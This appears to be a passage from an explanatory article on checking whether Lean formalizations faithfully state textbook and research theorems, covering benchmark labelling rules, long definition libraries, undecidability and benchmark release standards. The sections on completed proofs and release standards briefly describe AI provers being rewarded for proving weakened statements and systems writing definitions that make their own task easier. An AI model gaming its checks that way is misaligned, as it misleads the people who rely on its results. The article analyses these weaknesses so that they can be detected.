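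The other 48 changes depend more on which rule is applied than on how carefully anyone checked. One exercise in Axler's textbook is to show that every normal operator on a complex inner product space has a square root. The Lean version adds that the space has finite dimension, which the book assumes throughout. The experts accepted this addition, but Zhao's team rejects it, holding that a condition absent from the text must not be assumed, however standard it is.

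This rule is easy to apply uniformly, and nobody has to decide how long an argument can be before two statements stop counting as the same. But it works badly for Axler's exercise on orthogonal complements, which is false in infinite dimensions. A translator who followed the rule would have to write a false statement, because adding the missing condition would be marked as unfaithful. Browning's standard is better for a formal reward, because no prover can earn a reward from a false statement.

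The choice of rule also affects which automatic checker looks better. A plain model judge agreed with the original labels on 88.3% of the 300 items, and Zhao's tool agreed on 80.7%. With the new labels, agreement was 75.0% for the judge and 81.3% for the tool. The researchers told the judge to apply the stricter rule too, so the comparison is not obviously unfair, but they chose the rule that their own tool enforces.

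### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A reviewer can read a ProofNet exercise in a few minutes. Statements from research mathematics often involve objects that Mathlib does not define, and in those cases most of what the reviewer has to read is definitions.

Kevin Buzzard, who helped build AnnalsChallenge, gave two examples on Xena in November 2026. One is a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, proposed as an addition to *Formal Conjectures*. The conjecture relates the shape of certain geometric spaces to the equations that define them. Its formal statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take two and a half working weeks.

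Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

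Sometimes a reviewer finds that the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the main theorem. One paper, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result in these cases, but a reader could wrongly assume so because the papers come with Lean code.

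In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users then read some of the results. For one book, Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, but a reader could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. One person's verdict on one book doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection, but it shows how little the AI checks had guaranteed.

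### What a completed proof adds

Buzzard writes on Xena that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification. Such a proof is good evidence against some kinds of error but not others.

The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group is wrong and the code describes some other group, the real sporadic group is missing from the list, so the theorem is false and cannot be proved. A completed proof therefore rules out any error that leaves a finite simple group off the list.

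Suppose a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups defines one of the infinite families too broadly, so that it includes groups that don't belong. The theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove, so a completed proof would not reveal the error. In an extreme case, the family would include every finite simple group and the theorem would be trivial.

A proof can even make a weakened statement more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of the statements in a collection are faithful, 10% are false and 10% are weakened, and that a prover solves 90% of the weakened ones. How much its success says about a statement depends on how hard the faithful ones are:

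| | Faithful | False | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any proof | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Proved, if the prover solves 50% of faithful statements | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Proved, if the prover solves 5% of faithful statements | 31% | 0% | 69% |

When the faithful theorems are very hard to prove, most of the statements that do get proved are weakened versions. Mathematicians are therefore right to check the statement first when they hear that AI has quickly solved a famous problem.

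A reviewer can learn more from reading the proof than from knowing that it exists. If Axiom's proof follows the published argument, which runs to more than ten thousand pages, the statement is unlikely to be trivial, since a trivial statement would not need that argument. A proof is also better evidence if someone else fixed the definitions beforehand, because a system that writes its own definitions may arrive at ones that make its task easier.

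Proving small consequences of the definitions can test whether a list of finite simple groups includes any that don't belong. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If someone proves in Lean that the group called M₁₁ in the code is simple and has 7,920 elements, its definition must be right, so nobody has to read it. Similar proofs that every other group on the list belongs there would leave reviewers much less to check.

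### A correct theorem with a different written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions to these equations can blow up, together with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the proof with the code and found that they differ in places.

One difference is in a lemma about a periodic function F of two variables. The lemma concerns another function, N⁻¹F, obtained from F by solving an equation. In the paper, the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F. The Lean code requires m + 5. The paper's count appears to be right:

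1. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the waves falls at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by up to about |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation multiplies it by up to about |k|.
3. This leaves 1/|k|³, and the sum of 1/|k|³ over all nonzero frequencies in two dimensions is finite.

The Lean proof uses a sum of 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. Its lemma is weaker than the paper's, but Lean accepted the complete proof, so the lemmas used in the proof are strong enough.

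The other difference is in an upper bound for an integral involving the pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how fast the velocity changes from place to place, and the Lean proof uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They point out that Lean has not checked the written proof, though they don't claim that proof is wrong. This is a fair warning to a journal that might accept the code in place of peer review. It doesn't apply to a formal reward, which involves no written proof.

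A simpler example in the same paper shows that a Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof it is based on is wrong. Someone gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this proof in Lean, the model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. This helps a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads anyone checking the original argument.

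### Ambiguity and undecidability

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. The author picks one and defines n as the least natural number that, when substituted into the polynomial, leaves it with no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

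The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. For some polynomials there is a solution for every value of n, and then r is undefined. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial in the list, whether n exists, not even one that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops).

The proof relies on a known theorem that polynomial equations with nine unknowns can encode the behaviour of any computer program. Deciding whether n exists can therefore require deciding whether a given program runs forever on at least one input, which is harder than the halting problem. More complicated definitions of n make the question harder, without limit.

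It follows that no autoformalizer can always respond correctly with either a faithful translation or a report that the text has none. That is a much narrower result than it sounds:

- An autoformalizer that can also answer "I don't know" could avoid every mistake. The paper accepts that an autoformalizer will sometimes not know.
- The theorem is about the worst case, so it gives no information about how often a real textbook contains such a definition.
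- If human reasoning can do no more than an algorithm, expert reviewers have the same limit.
- A translator can write "if n is the least number such that …, then …" without knowing whether n exists. If the author also claims that it exists, the translator can state that separately, and the claim may turn out to be false or impossible to prove.

Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers, `sInf`, returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation of the example would therefore set n = 0 and r = 1 where the textbook's n does not exist, and Lean would accept the proof. A reviewer can guard against this by checking that every object defined in a statement really exists.

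### Release standards and their cost

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose standards for anyone who publishes a benchmark:

| Standard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Mark unsolved problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry` | A prover cites the unproved statement as a fact |
| Turn off automatic variables | Lean treats a misspelled name as a new variable |
| Allow no axioms | A prover cites an axiom instead of proving it |
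| Record the Lean and Mathlib versions | The statement stops compiling or changes meaning after an update |
| Run basic checkers | Subtraction and division behave in unexpected ways |
| Check that the statement covers the whole problem | The translator leaves out part of the conclusion |

The first five take almost no effort, since each needs only a line of code or a program that runs automatically. Two of them, the ban on axioms and the use of `proof_wanted`, mainly close loopholes in how proofs are accepted. Only the last deals directly with weakened statements, and it takes a lot of work because somebody has to understand the problem.

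The same researchers call human review the gold standard, but it costs far more than their GPT-5.2 audit, which cost $6.86 for 92 problems, or about 7 cents each. At that price, auditing FormalMATH's 5,560 problems would cost about $415. A person who spent ten minutes on each, as the second readers of PutnamBench did, would need over 900 hours. At the same pace, AlphaProof's 80 million training statements would take more than 6,000 working years. People can only read a sample at that scale, but 300 randomly chosen statements would take 50 hours and are enough to estimate an error rate of around 20% to within about 5 points.

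In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) want every new benchmark to include a formal and an informal version of each problem's statement and proof. If miniF2F's makers had done this, they would have found its false statements before release instead of leaving others to discover them over four years. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that one person who knows Lean could write all the formal proofs for miniF2F in a few months, although a single IMO problem took more than 1,200 lines.

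The main objection is that developers will train their models on published proofs, which is why PutnamBench asks people to keep proofs private. Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that secrecy slows research, and that developers should publish their training data instead. But a benchmark's makers could write proofs without publishing them, which would still show that no statement is false. This has also taken less work since 2025, because provers can now write many of the proofs. They took less than seven weeks to prove 40 of the AnnalsChallenge statements. However, a proof doesn't reveal that a statement has been weakened, and the standard cannot apply to open conjectures.

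Benchmark makers can also limit how much code reviewers have to read. LeanEval, a public leaderboard on Lean's website, accepts new problems only after a review, while comparator checks submitted proofs automatically. LeanEval asks for problems that mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup. This keeps the review manageable but excludes much of current mathematics. Of the 207 papers that Browning and colleagues rated, only 40 had main theorems that a translator could state directly with existing Mathlib definitions.
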